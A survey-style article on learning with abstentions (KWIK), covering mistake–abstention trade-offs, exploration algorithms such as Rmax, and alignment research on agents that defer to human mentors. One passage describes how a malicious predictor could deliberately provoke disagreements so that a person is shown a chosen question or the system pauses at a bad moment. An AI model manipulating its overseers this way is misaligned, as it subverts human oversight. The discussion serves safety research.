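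A mistake corresponds to a broken egg in the egg-drop puzzle. A learner allowed k mistakes has k + 1 eggs, because the last egg corresponds to enumeration. For k = 1, adjusting the learner's threshold in the same way as the puzzle's step sizes reduces its abstentions from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|).

This learner must still track the whole version space. Sayedi and colleagues found a fast alternative for disjunctions, which are rules that are true if at least one of certain variables is true. Suppose a diner reacts to a dish whenever it contains at least one of several unknown allergens among n ingredients. The learner sorts ingredients into allergens, safe ones and ones it hasn't classified. It predicts a reaction if the dish contains a known allergen, and no reaction if every ingredient is known to be safe. Otherwise, if the dish has exactly one unclassified ingredient, the learner abstains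 and uses the label to classify that ingredient. If the dish has two or more, it predicts a reaction, and if the diner doesn't react, it classifies them all as safe.

Each mistake classifies at least two ingredients and each abstention at least one, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most n − 2M times. With 20 ingredients, it makes at most ten mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and abstentions combined. If no mistakes are allowed, a learner may have to abstain 1,048,575 times on the same class, because a disjunction is a conjunction with true and false exchanged. A more elaborate version, which also stores pairs of ingredients that contain at least one allergen, makes at most n/3 mistakes but may abstain up to 3n/2 − 3M times.

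This is a strong argument against the KWIK rule in applications where a mistake is bad but tolerable. It doesn't apply where a single mistake can't be undone, as with the traps studied in the work on mentors.

### The exact number for a given class

The formula of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the size of the class, but classes of the same size can require very different numbers of abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, find the exact number for each class. Littlestone had already found the exact number of mistakes for learners that must always answer. This number, called Littlestone's dimension, is the most mistakes an adversary can force, and an optimal algorithm makes no more.

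The extended version represents the adversary's plan as a tree whose branching points are inputs. Two solid branches leave each input, one for each wrong prediction the learner could make, and a dashed branch shows which label the adversary will reveal if the learner abstains. For a class H and a limit of k mistakes, the extended Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds with a mistake or an abstention that some such plan can force on every deterministic learner that stays within the limit. Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm never exceeds this number. Whenever the surviving hypotheses disagree and it still has mistakes left, the algorithm calculates how many more mistakes and abstentions the adversary could force after a wrong yes, a wrong no or an abstention, and picks the response with the best worst case.

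They calculate the dimension exactly for threshold rules. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the figures are:

| Permitted mistakes | Sayedi and colleagues' bound on abstentions | Exact worst case, mistakes and abstentions together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 11 |

Allowing the learner one mistake removes over 95% of the abstentions, and allowing a fourth makes little further difference. A learner allowed ten mistakes never has to abstain, because the halving algorithm makes at most ten. For other classes, the number of abstentions does not fall gradually. If a lock has infinitely many possible codes, a learner allowed one mistake never has to abstain, but the adversary can make a learner allowed none abstain without limit.

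With k = 0, Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm becomes enumeration, so enumeration is optimal for every class of yes-or-no functions without noise. The number of times it abstains is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the hypotheses that fit the earlier labels still disagree on each new input.

In a separate literature, this number is called the eluder dimension. Russo and Van Roy introduced it to analyse exploration in reinforcement learning. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) describes it as the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the function's values so far never reveal the next one, and compares it to the dimension of a vector space. For yes-or-no functions, *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) requires that, at each input, some function matches the target on all earlier inputs but differs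 from it on the current one. A noise-free KWIK learner must abstain in exactly this situation, so the two numbers are equal. The paper's general upper limit on the eluder dimension is the smaller of |X| and |H| − 1, which are the bounds for memorization and enumeration.

The class of parity functions falls far below that limit. Under a parity rule for n switches, a light is on exactly when an odd number of switches in a particular subset are on. There are 2ⁿ such rules, as many as there are alarm rules, but *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* proves that their eluder dimension is at most n. Parities are linear functions in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so the argument from the navigation problem applies, and only an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones can force an abstention. With 20 switches, enumeration abstains at most 20 times for parities and up to 1,048,575 times for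 conjunctions.

In the worst case, every class of yes-or-no functions requires at least as many abstentions as a parity class of the same size. The adversary can always reveal a label that at least half of the surviving hypotheses predict, so each abstention removes at most half of them. It can therefore force at least log₂|H| abstentions, which is n for the parities. If H is infinite, the adversary can always reveal a label that infinitely many surviving hypotheses predict, so it can force abstentions forever. Hanneke (2024), in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*, proves both facts for any finite set of labels: the eluder dimension is at least of order log|H|, and it is infinite for every infinite class. A noise-free KWIK learner for yes-or-no functions therefore has a finite bound only if its hypothesis class is finite. This result does not extend to linear functions with real-valued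 outputs, because a single label can rule out all but a small part of an infinite class.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* partly explains what makes a class hard by relating the eluder dimension to two simpler patterns. In the first, as with the lock, the class has a base function and a set of inputs where, for each input, some other function differs from the base at that input and nowhere else in the set. In the second, as with thresholds, the inputs are in order and, for each input, some function agrees with the base before that input and disagrees from it onwards. If the longest pattern of either kind has m inputs, the eluder dimension is at least m and at most 4^m. A class of yes-or-no functions can have a very large KWIK bound only if it contains a fairly long pattern of one of these kinds.

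ReLU units, a building block of neural networks, also show the lock pattern. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x + b), where the weights w and offset b are unknown. With suitable weights and offset, it outputs zero almost everywhere and a small positive value near one chosen direction. The number of such directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. If the adversary shows them one after another and reports zero each time, the learner can't rule out a positive value at the next, and it has to abstain whenever that value would be more than 2ε. Linear functions of the same d inputs have a noise-free KWIK bound of d, but adding this simple nonlinearity can make the number of abstentions grow exponentially with d.

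In 2008, Li and colleagues asked for a notion of dimension from which to derive KWIK bounds. For yes-or-no functions without noise, the extended Littlestone dimension with k = 0 is a complete answer. No one seems to have found an equally exact measure for noisy observations. A version of the eluder dimension with a tolerance exists for real-valued functions, but researchers have mainly used it to bound the regret of agents that explore, which is a different task from bounding the abstentions of a learner that must be accurate whenever it answers.

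### When only some inputs are adversarial

Many of the large bounds above depend on an adversary that picks every input. A rule that flags every temperature above some real-valued cut-off is easy to learn from random examples, yet an adversary can force endless mistakes or abstentions by closing in on the cut-off. Goel and colleagues proposed an intermediate setting in which an adversary inserts inputs among random ones. The labels are always correct, but the learner never finds out which inputs were inserted. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was random.

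Results in this setting depend on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in a class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The temperature rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can flag the lower of two temperatures and pass the higher. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs and the class has VC dimension 1, the algorithm in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* makes at most 48 mistakes over a million rounds and abstains on at most two ordinary inputs on average.

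The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that even at VC dimension 1, a learner must trade mistakes against abstentions, and at least one of them must grow as a power of the number of rounds T. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) put the minimum for the two combined at order √T, or about a thousand in a million rounds, ignoring constants. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs* gives the whole trade-off when the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. For VC dimension d and any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can hold its mistakes to order T^α and its expected abstentions on ordinary inputs to order dT^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can do better.

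KWIK allows no mistakes, which is the α = 0 extreme of this trade-off. For some classes, including some of VC dimension 1, a learner that makes no mistakes must abstain on a constant fraction of the ordinary inputs, however long the run lasts.

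## What an agent does with "I don't know"

When a KWIK learner outputs ⊥, the protocol supplies the label. An agent that uses such a learner to predict the results of its actions still has to choose what to do, and it gets no label until someone acts. It can try the unfamiliar action and observe the result, or it can ask a person for help. These two responses lead to very different guarantees, even with the same predictor.

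### Exploring what the model leaves open

Rmax, an exploration algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz, makes the agent try whatever it does not yet know. It requires a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and an upper limit on the reward per step. As *The many faces of optimism* (2008) describes it, the agent's initial model assumes that every action in every state leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent records what really happens, and once it has tried an action in a state often enough to estimate the results precisely, that state–action pair counts as known and the estimate replaces the initial assumption. The agent always follows the policy that is best in its current model. That policy is either near-optimal in the real environment or takes the agent to an unknown pair, where it collects new data.

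Rmax's statistics amount to a simple KWIK learner, which keeps a separate count for each pair and abstains until the count is high enough. Li and colleagues' general version, KWIK-Rmax, works with any KWIK learner for the transitions and any KWIK learner for the rewards. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, use the same construction, which repeats four steps:

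1. The agent consults both learners about the states and actions it might meet.
2. Where the reward learner outputs ⊥, the agent fills in the maximum reward. Where the transition learner outputs ⊥, it fills in a move to the fictitious state.
3. It finds the best policy in the resulting model and takes that policy's next action.
4. It gives the learners the observed reward and next state, which are the labels they lacked if they had abstained on this pair.

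The agent in the navigation problem did the same when it assumed that edges of unknown cost were free.

Section 7 of the 2011 version of the KWIK paper turns the learners' KWIK bounds into a bound on the agent's behaviour. Call a step bad if the agent's policy, starting from its current state, is worth more than ε less than the best policy from that state. Let V_max be the largest possible discounted total reward and B the total number of abstentions the two learners can make. With probability at least 1−δ, the number of bad steps is at most on the order of

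B · V_max / (ε(1−γ)),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on the model's optimism about unknown pairs, which it treats as having the highest possible value. As a result, the agent's policy has at least about as high a value in the model as the best policy has in reality. The model is accurate wherever both learners have answered, so the policy's real value can fall short of its value in the model only if the agent reaches an unknown pair. This shortfall is at most V_max times the probability of reaching one within roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, since later rewards count for little. On a bad step the shortfall exceeds ε, so this probability is at least about ε/V_max. An agent that kept having bad steps would therefore keep reaching unknown pairs, using up one of the B abstentions each time.

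Suppose γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε = 1. Then V_max is 10, and each abstention can account for about 100 bad steps. The learners must also be much more precise than ε, because small errors accumulate over a long plan. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison require predicted rewards to be accurate to at least ε(1−γ)/32, which is about 0.003 here. Estimating one average reward that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 190,000 samples by the Hoeffding formula. The bound is polynomial, but it can exceed the length of any real run.

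Researchers still use this argument, often with a model that has fewer parts to learn. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) applies it to tasks whose rewards depend on the history, where a finite automaton tracks the relevant part. Ordinary Rmax would treat each combination of environment state, automaton state and action as a separate unknown. With 100 environment states, 10 automaton states and 4 actions, there would be 4,000 unknowns. The paper's algorithm, QR-Max, learns how the environment behaves once instead of once per automaton state, which leaves 100 × 4 + 100 × 10 = 1,400 unknowns.

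Linear structure can help in the same way. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, give a KWIK algorithm for noisy linear functions whose abstentions grow as n/ε⁴ for n variables, ignoring logarithms, compared with n³/ε⁴ for Strehl and Littman's algorithm. The algorithm starts with one made-up observation per variable, which sets that variable's initial weight to zero, and abstains whenever the made-up observations could still noticeably distort its prediction. In a variant for learning rewards, the made-up observations contain a high reward instead of zero, so the algorithm gives an optimistic estimate for an unfamiliar input instead of outputting ⊥.

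One experiment used a simulated stock market with three sectors of two stocks each. Owning a rising stock earned a reward and owning a falling one incurred a loss, but the agent saw only the total. Over 20 runs of 250 steps, the optimistic variant and the new KWIK algorithm with ⊥ ("I don't know") replaced by the maximum reward did equally well and learned fastest. Linear regression with no deliberate exploration took longer, and linear regression that explored by occasionally acting at random never found the correct model. Random actions may miss the informative cases that ⊥ identifies.

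None of this protects the agent from traps. In Kosoy's two-state world, where action *a* keeps earning 1 and action *b* leads to 0 forever, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent knows only that no reward exceeds 2. It tries *a* and finds that repeating it is worth 10. As far as it knows, *b* could earn 2 at every step, for a total of 20, so it takes *b* and is trapped. The bound counts both of these steps as bad but none of the later ones, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, and every policy is worth 0 once the agent is trapped. The agent therefore satisfies the theorem even though it has lost nearly everything it could have earned.

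This is a reasonable standard in environments where every mistake is recoverable. Kosoy's mirror worlds also show that no algorithm could reliably avoid the trap without prior knowledge or help. But optimism adds avoidable risk, because an agent that already has a safe and adequate action will leave it for an unknown one whenever the unknown one might be better.

### Calling in a teacher

Exploration can also be impractically slow when a KWIK learner needs exponentially many abstentions. An agent may need 2ⁿ attempts to open a lock with an n-bit code, but Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison point out that a teacher needs to demonstrate the combination only once.

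In an earlier scheme that Walsh developed with other colleagues, the agent and a teacher took turns, and the agent used mistake-bound learners, which never abstain. When data are missing, such a learner may predict that an action will fail, so the agent waits for a demonstration instead of trying it. This works for the lock, but it wastes the teacher's time on what the agent could easily find out itself. In a Markov decision process with no special structure, the number of demonstrations can grow with the number of state–action pairs, although Rmax would need none.

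The 2011 scheme combines the two kinds of learner, using a noise-tolerant version of Sayedi and colleagues' protocol. Each learner may abstain a limited number of times and make a limited number of mistakes. When its predictor outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"), the agent explores, as Rmax does, instead of calling the teacher. The teacher steps in when the agent is confidently too pessimistic, the error that exploration cannot correct, because an agent that expects an action to fail never tries it.

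At the start of each episode, the agent announces how much reward it expects to earn. The teacher compares this figure with the value of its own policy and gives a demonstration if the figure is too low. For example, suppose the teacher's policy is worth 10, the agent must come within 2 of that, and the learners are precise enough to make the agent's value estimates accurate to within 1 once it has learned enough. The teacher then demonstrates whenever the agent announces less than 9.

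- If the agent announces 12 and earns 5, its model is too optimistic. Its own disappointing experience will correct the model, so a demonstration is unnecessary.
- If it announces 6, its model must value the teacher's policy at 6 or less, because the agent always picks the policy that its model rates highest. That policy is really worth 10, so a demonstration will very probably reveal something the model has wrong.
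- If it announces 9 and is right to within 1, it earns at least 8, which is good enough.

The guarantee bounds the number of demonstrations by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1−γ) and the number of pessimistic mistakes the learners can make. The bound does not depend on the number of abstentions. The number of steps the agent spends doing markedly worse than the teacher between demonstrations is also polynomial, but the scheme does not try to minimise it, because Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison judge that saving a teacher's time matters far more than avoiding an agent's failed attempts. That priority is sensible for a robot stacking blocks, but the scheme offers no safety where a failed attempt does lasting harm.

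The first experiment was a simulated blocks world with noisy actions. The agent had to learn which three or four facts must all be true before it can pick up or put down a block, and how often each action succeeds. Each action had a reliable version that worked 80% of the time and an unreliable version that worked 20% of the time. The pure KWIK agent never received a demonstration, because its expectations stayed high, and it spent exponentially long testing possible conditions. The pure mistake-bound agent learned the conditions from its first demonstration but went on receiving them for several more episodes, which it used to learn the probabilities. The combined agent typically needed one demonstration and then learned the probabilities by itself. Across 30 trials, it received a later demonstration only twice, when bad luck had given it an inaccurate estimate.

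In the second experiment, the agent could shoot a monster, the wumpus, or pick berries in a chain of five locations. It lost 5 points for a live wumpus and gained 2 for a berry. The teacher hunted as well as possible but ignored the berries. The KWIK agent explored fruitlessly, and the mistake-bound agent learned to hunt but rarely discovered the berries. The combined agent found the berries first. It then concluded that it could do no better, so its announced expectation dropped and the teacher showed it how to hunt. It ended up doing both, so it outperformed its teacher. Both problems suit the method well, since each has one part that the agent can explore and another that it practically can't, but the results confirm that separating the two parts saves demonstrations.

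The scheme assumes that the agent can report its expectations. If it can't, the teacher can watch it for several episodes and estimate how well it is doing. The teacher must wait long enough for the agent to finish whatever it can learn alone, so that ordinary exploration doesn't look like incompetence.

*KWIK Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan and Ravindran, 2015) uses ⊥ ("I don't know") as the signal to ask an expert. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't observe rewards and has to infer what the expert values from the expert's choices. Nagarajan and Ravindran want the agent to ask before it takes "a non-optimal and possibly dangerous action" that the expert could have prevented. Their agent describes each action in the current state by a list of features, such as how much its long-run consequences involve reaching the goal of a maze or stepping in a puddle. An unknown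 weight vector w turns the features into a value. The agent compares each available action with the best so far, using a KWIK classifier to predict which of the two has the higher value under w. If the classifier outputs ⊥, the agent asks the expert which is preferable.

A classifier like this can't always be right while asking a limited number of questions, because an adversary could keep presenting pairs of actions that are ever closer in value. Nagarajan and Ravindran therefore require it to be right only when the two values differ by more than a set margin, and allow any number of errors within that margin. With five actions there are four comparisons, so to choose an action within 0.2 of the best, the agent uses a margin of 0.05. Each comparison can then lose at most 0.05 in value, for a total loss of at most 0.2. This bound holds when the agent has settled every comparison without asking.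 If it asks, it acts on the expert's answer, which may be wrong.

They bound the number of questions only for inputs described by a single number, where the classifier must find the point that separates the two labels. The method divides a line of length 1 into 2/ε segments and asks repeatedly in each one until the majority answer is reliable, which takes on the order of (1/ε³) ln(2/(εδ)) questions in total. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 6,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. They leave classifiers for richer inputs to future work and report no experiments.

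It is also a strong assumption that the agent starts out knowing the features of each action's long-run consequences, and so is uncertain only about how much the expert values them. An agent that didn't know what an action would lead to could not describe that action to the classifier.

### Deferring to a person for safety

KWIK attracted researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, because it rules out errors instead of making them rare. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues' *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) sets out a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. It aims for guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and cites Li, Littman and Walsh's 2008 paper as a precedent. KWIK's own guarantee is stronger in that the learner must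 be accurate from its first answer, but weaker in that it limits the number of requests for help without setting a date by which they must end.

Their agenda discusses KWIK at greater length under "inductive ambiguity identification", the problem of getting a system to detect when its training data don't settle a new case. The main example is a well-known parable about an army classifier trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the classifier learned to recognise the weather. The agenda adds a similar story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days. A classifier identified the bugs very accurately by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

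A KWIK learner could keep both "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness" as hypotheses. The two would give different labels to a photograph of an American tank in sunshine, so the learner would output ⊥ and ask a person for the label. Taylor and colleagues find the main alternatives less suitable. A Bayesian classifier would be uncertain about the same photograph only if its designers had included a variable for the effect of light. Conformal prediction allows errors at a regular rate, and even one error might be unacceptable. Most active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person labels, assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. The Soviets could break that assumption by disguising their tanks once they learned that the classifier was in use.

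Taylor and colleagues also list two obstacles. Efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables, and the guarantee requires the class to contain a correct hypothesis. If the two hypotheses above were both wrong but agreed on a photograph, the learner would give their shared answer instead of saying "I don't know". An "agnostic" version of KWIK by Szita and Szepesvári relaxes the requirement for a correct hypothesis, but even for linear functions it may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Taylor and colleagues therefore treat KWIK as a starting point and call for variants that can handle classes such as neural networks, probably under different statistical assumptions.

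A system that identifies ambiguity stops and consults a person when its data don't determine what to do. Taylor and colleagues go further and ask whether a system's whole objective could be to do what a trusted person would have done after some thought. The person's answer would then be the standard for judging the action as well as a source of information about the world.

*Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk by Jessica Taylor that MIRI published, raises the same two obstacles. Taylor remarks that the real universe won't be in the learner's hypothesis class, since "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". The talk then restates the problem in Bayesian terms:

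1. The system has a prior Q, which assigns a probability to every function f from inputs to the labels 0 and 1.
2. The prior is wrong in some way. The functions really follow a different distribution P, which the system doesn't know.
3. The system should nevertheless do almost as well, on average over P, as if it had known P from the start.
4. To make this possible, Q must contain a "grain of truth": for some number k, Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

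The last premise means that Q is a mixture in which P has weight 1/k. With k = 100, P makes up 1% of the system's beliefs, and the system doesn't know which 1%. If P puts all its probability on one function h*, the condition becomes Q(h*) ≥ 1/100, which is ordinary realizability with a minimum prior weight. The new version therefore allows even someone who knows P to be uncertain about the truth, but it still assumes realizability, because Q must give positive probability to every function that has positive probability under P.

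Under this condition, any event is at most k times as likely under P as under Q. If k = 100 and the system acts only when the chance of a catastrophe under Q is below one in a million, the true chance is below one in 10,000. So k determines how much extra caution the system needs to make up for its flawed prior. Taylor's tentative results suggested that a system could do well while avoiding catastrophes in some settings, including online supervised learning. Taylor described the work as unfinished.

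The usual theory of online learning does not already solve this, as posts from the same research programme explain. According to *Online Learning 3*, standard regret bounds often grow with the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, so a single catastrophic outcome can make them useless. If ordinary losses are at most 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of a million, the bound becomes a million times larger. *Online Learning 2* describes Taylor's idea for making exploration safe. Before acting for real, the system goes through a phase in which it may choose catastrophic options, because they are only simulated or because overseers evaluate them without carrying them out. An optimistic agent would be harmless in that phase, provided the options are evaluated correctly.

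Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page on a reference site that covers AI alignment, applies KWIK to predicting how a person would answer questions. The method resembles enumeration, but the hypotheses are 100 experts, at least one of which predicts well. The learner scores the experts on the person's answers and outputs ⊥ when the predictions of those with good records differ by more than ε. According to the page, KWIK learnability is hard to show for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors. The results on conjunctions and ReLU units support this, since the number of abstentions can be exponential for those classes.

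The page links to Paul Christiano's Arbital article *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, which poses a problem without mentioning KWIK. A system answers 100,000 questions a day, but a person has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if any of the system's answers is unacceptable, and the aim is to have as few bad days as possible. Christiano assumes that, over any sequence of questions on which the system gets feedback, its predictions will be at most 10 bits worse in total than those of some acceptable predictor. A day is good if they are less than 1 bit worse that day.

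If the person answers one randomly chosen question a day, the system may have a million bad days. On a bad day it may be only 1 bit worse over all 100,000 questions, so the answer to a random question provides 1/100,000 of a bit on average, and using up 10 bits takes 100,000 × 10 days. If the system has an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in a thousand is good, the person can answer the question on which the hypotheses disagree most, and the system will have at most 1,000 bad days. Christiano doubts that any strategy can do much better in the worst case, because about a thousand equally likely models could each make one peculiar prediction.

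A powerful predictor may be opaque, with no list of hypotheses to compare, so disagreement between hypotheses can't show where it is likely to fail. KWIK algorithms that compare surviving hypotheses face the same difficulty, because they need access to a version space. The predictor's errors don't reliably show where it is likely to fail either, because a prediction can be wrong when the predictor is poor or when the person's answer was unpredictable. Only the first kind of error is worth correcting.

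Christiano's forum summary, *Active learning for opaque predictors*, describes a case where the errors are deliberate. The predictor gives equal probability to the intended model of the world and to a hypothesis that its observations come from a hostile simulation. The two make the same predictions in almost every case, so ordinary feedback may never distinguish them, but a single answer in one of the few cases where they differ would rule out the simulation hypothesis.

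A reply, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, identifies a danger in seeking out disagreements. A malicious predictor could disagree on purpose about some strange question so that the system asks a person about it, with bad results. The reply proposes taking questions one at a time, as they come up. If the predictors with good records agree, the system gives their answer; otherwise it asks the person and passes on the person's answer. The reply notes the resemblance to KWIK. A malicious predictor can't invent a question under this scheme, though it can still wait for one it wants the person to see. It can also force the system to pause for advice at a bad moment, since the protocol doesn't control when ⊥ ("I don't know") occurs. As a partial remedy, the reply suggests looking ahead for questions that are likely to cause disagreement, using a search too weak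 for predictors to exploit.

### Whose action supplies the label

An optimistic agent and a deferential one can use the same KWIK learner and receive ⊥ for the same action, but they receive different labels afterwards. An Rmax agent that is unsure what action *b* does will take *b* and find out. This gives the learner the output for the input on which it abstained, as the KWIK protocol requires, which is why Li and colleagues can convert a limit on abstentions into a limit on bad steps. If the agent lets a mentor choose and the mentor takes *a*, the agent sees what *a* does. Unless its hypotheses link the two actions, as they do in Kosoy's mirror worlds, it learns nothing about *b*, and its learner may output ⊥ for *b* again the next time it meets the same situation. If the agent asked for help every time any action was unknown, a sensible mentor who never took *b* could leave it asking forever.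 This would not violate the KWIK bound, because the learner would never have received the labels that the protocol requires.

One way to restore the bound is to predict the person's response instead of what would happen in the world. Nagarajan and Ravindran's classifier predicts which action the expert prefers, and the question-answering schemes predict what the person would say. The person's reply is then the missing label, regardless of what would actually have happened. However, the system can be no better than the judgement it imitates, except where it can generalise from clear cases to ones the person would get wrong.

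An agent can also accept that some actions will stay unknown. If it has learned from its mentor that *a* is good enough, it can take *a* without ever finding out what *b* does. It needs to ask only when none of the actions it understands is acceptable. Unlike Rmax, which is optimistic about unknown actions, such an agent treats them as possibly terrible. This reversal is the basis of the pessimistic agents in universal AI.

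## When universal-AI agents query a mentor

In their work on curiosity, Cohen and colleagues studied universal-AI agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They proved that, unless some course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent can't stop exploring any course of action, because in some computable world one more try would bring maximal reward forever, and the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in that world too. To survive in this setting, an agent has to meet a weaker standard of optimality, and it can leave exploration to a mentor.

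Two early agents query a mentor. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, described BoMAI, which hands whole episodes to a human mentor. The more information it expects to gain about the world and the mentor, the more likely it is to query. It starts with finite uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information, which means that the expected sum of its squared query probabilities is finite. Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in response to their own negative result, uses a similar rule without episodes, and its query probability tends to 0. Both agents' expected reward eventually reaches at least the mentor's level. In a simulated 10×10 grid with traps, Mentee queried on about 6.7% of steps. It outperformed its mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. It also outperformed three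 asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap.

Between queries, however, Mentee maximises expected reward under its Bayesian mixture. If it has generalised badly, it can still take a fatal action that it wrongly believes to be good. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent differs from Mentee in how it acts on its own as well as in when it asks.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

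The pessimistic agent has a posterior over a countable class of world-models and another over a countable class of mentor-models, which are policies the mentor might be following. It updates the first after every step and the second only after queries, because those are the only times it sees the mentor choose an action.

The agent plans with a top set of world-models, which it forms by adding models in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fixed fraction β. It scores each policy by its lowest value under any model in the top set, and follows the policy with the highest score. Cohen and Hutter call this score the pessimistic value. In the following example, the agent can take a familiar route or a shortcut, and values lie between 0 and 1.

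| World-model | Posterior weight | Value of familiar route | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.9 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would take the shortcut, which has an expected value of about 0.83, against 0.52 for the familiar route. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 would too, because its top set contains only the first two models. At β = 0.95 the third model joins the top set and the shortcut's worst case drops to 0, so the agent takes the familiar route, which has a pessimistic value of 0.5. At β = 0.99 all four models are in the top set and both routes have a worst case of 0. The agent then queries the mentor, as it does whenever no policy has a positive pessimistic value.

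A larger β therefore makes the agent more cautious, up to the point where it can do nothing alone. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which agents that always planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's rule limits this pessimism by letting the agent disregard its least probable models.

The agent also queries when the mentor might do much better than its own cautious plan. At each step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior weights, and calculates the value of following that mentor-model in that world. It queries if this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, which could be drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Suppose the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the sampled pair gives 0.9. The random amount is below the difference of 0.4 with probability 20%. If half of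 all draws give such a pair and the rest show no advantage, the agent queries with probability 10%.

The random amount can be arbitrarily small, so even a slight advantage gives some chance of a query. It is always positive, so the agent does not query if the mentor offers no advantage in any plausible pair of models.

In Kosoy's mirror worlds, where one of two actions leads to a permanent trap, an agent with β = 0.9 has both worlds in its top set. Each first action is worth 0 in one of these worlds, so the agent queries the mentor, and one query is enough. With β = 0.4, one world, with weight 0.5, is enough to fill the top set, and the agent acts as if that world were certain. It falls into the trap half the time, so having a mentor available doesn't protect the agent if β is too low.

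Unlike in enumeration, disagreement among plausible models is not enough to trigger a query. At β = 0.95 in the table above, the top models disagree completely about the shortcut, but the agent can leave that disagreement unresolved because the familiar route is acceptable in all of them.

### Matching the mentor while asking less

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy both belong to the agent's classes, and that the rewards the agent really receives never fall below some small positive number. Its models may still predict rewards of zero. Under these assumptions they prove two results, each of which holds with probability 1:

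- In the limit, the value of the agent's own policy is at least that of the mentor's policy.
- The query probability tends to 0.

The proof starts from the fact that, in Bayesian prediction, each world-model either loses all its weight as data accumulate or comes to correctly predict the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour. Eventually every model in the top set predicts these consequences correctly, so the pessimistic value of the agent's policy approaches its true value.

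Suppose the mentor's policy nevertheless kept being better by some fixed margin. The true world-model and the true mentor-model keep some weight forever, so each time this happened, the agent would have at least some fixed chance of drawing that pair and querying. It would also have some chance of querying several times in a row, so it would learn what follows from one step of the mentor's policy, then from two, and so on. Once the top models predicted the first k steps correctly, the pessimistic value would reflect any advantage within those steps, and the agent would have planned to take it. The mentor's remaining advantage would have to lie more than k steps ahead, for every k. Discounting makes this impossible. For example, with γ = 0.9, everything more than 50 steps ahead is worth at most about 0.005.

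The second result follows from the first. If no plausible pair of models gives the mentor a lasting advantage, the random positive amount eventually prevents nearly all queries. Queries triggered by a pessimistic value of 0 also stop, because real rewards never fall that low and the top models come to predict them accurately. Neither result gives a rate, so the agent could take arbitrarily long to reach the mentor's level.

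The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2, so its average reward is 3/4. They prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. They also expect, on informal grounds, that such an agent would outdo a human mentor in complex environments. A 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and they suspect that people overlook such patterns very often.

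### Events without precedent

Neither result rules out a disaster along the way. For that, Cohen and Hutter have a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. An event E is any condition that a program could check from the history and the latest action, within a limit on computing time and memory. Let μ be the true world-model and w(μ) its prior weight. With probability at least

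1 − (1−β)/(c_E w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Over the agent's whole lifetime, E either never happens or first happens on a step where the mentor chose the action. The constant c_E is positive and depends on the event.

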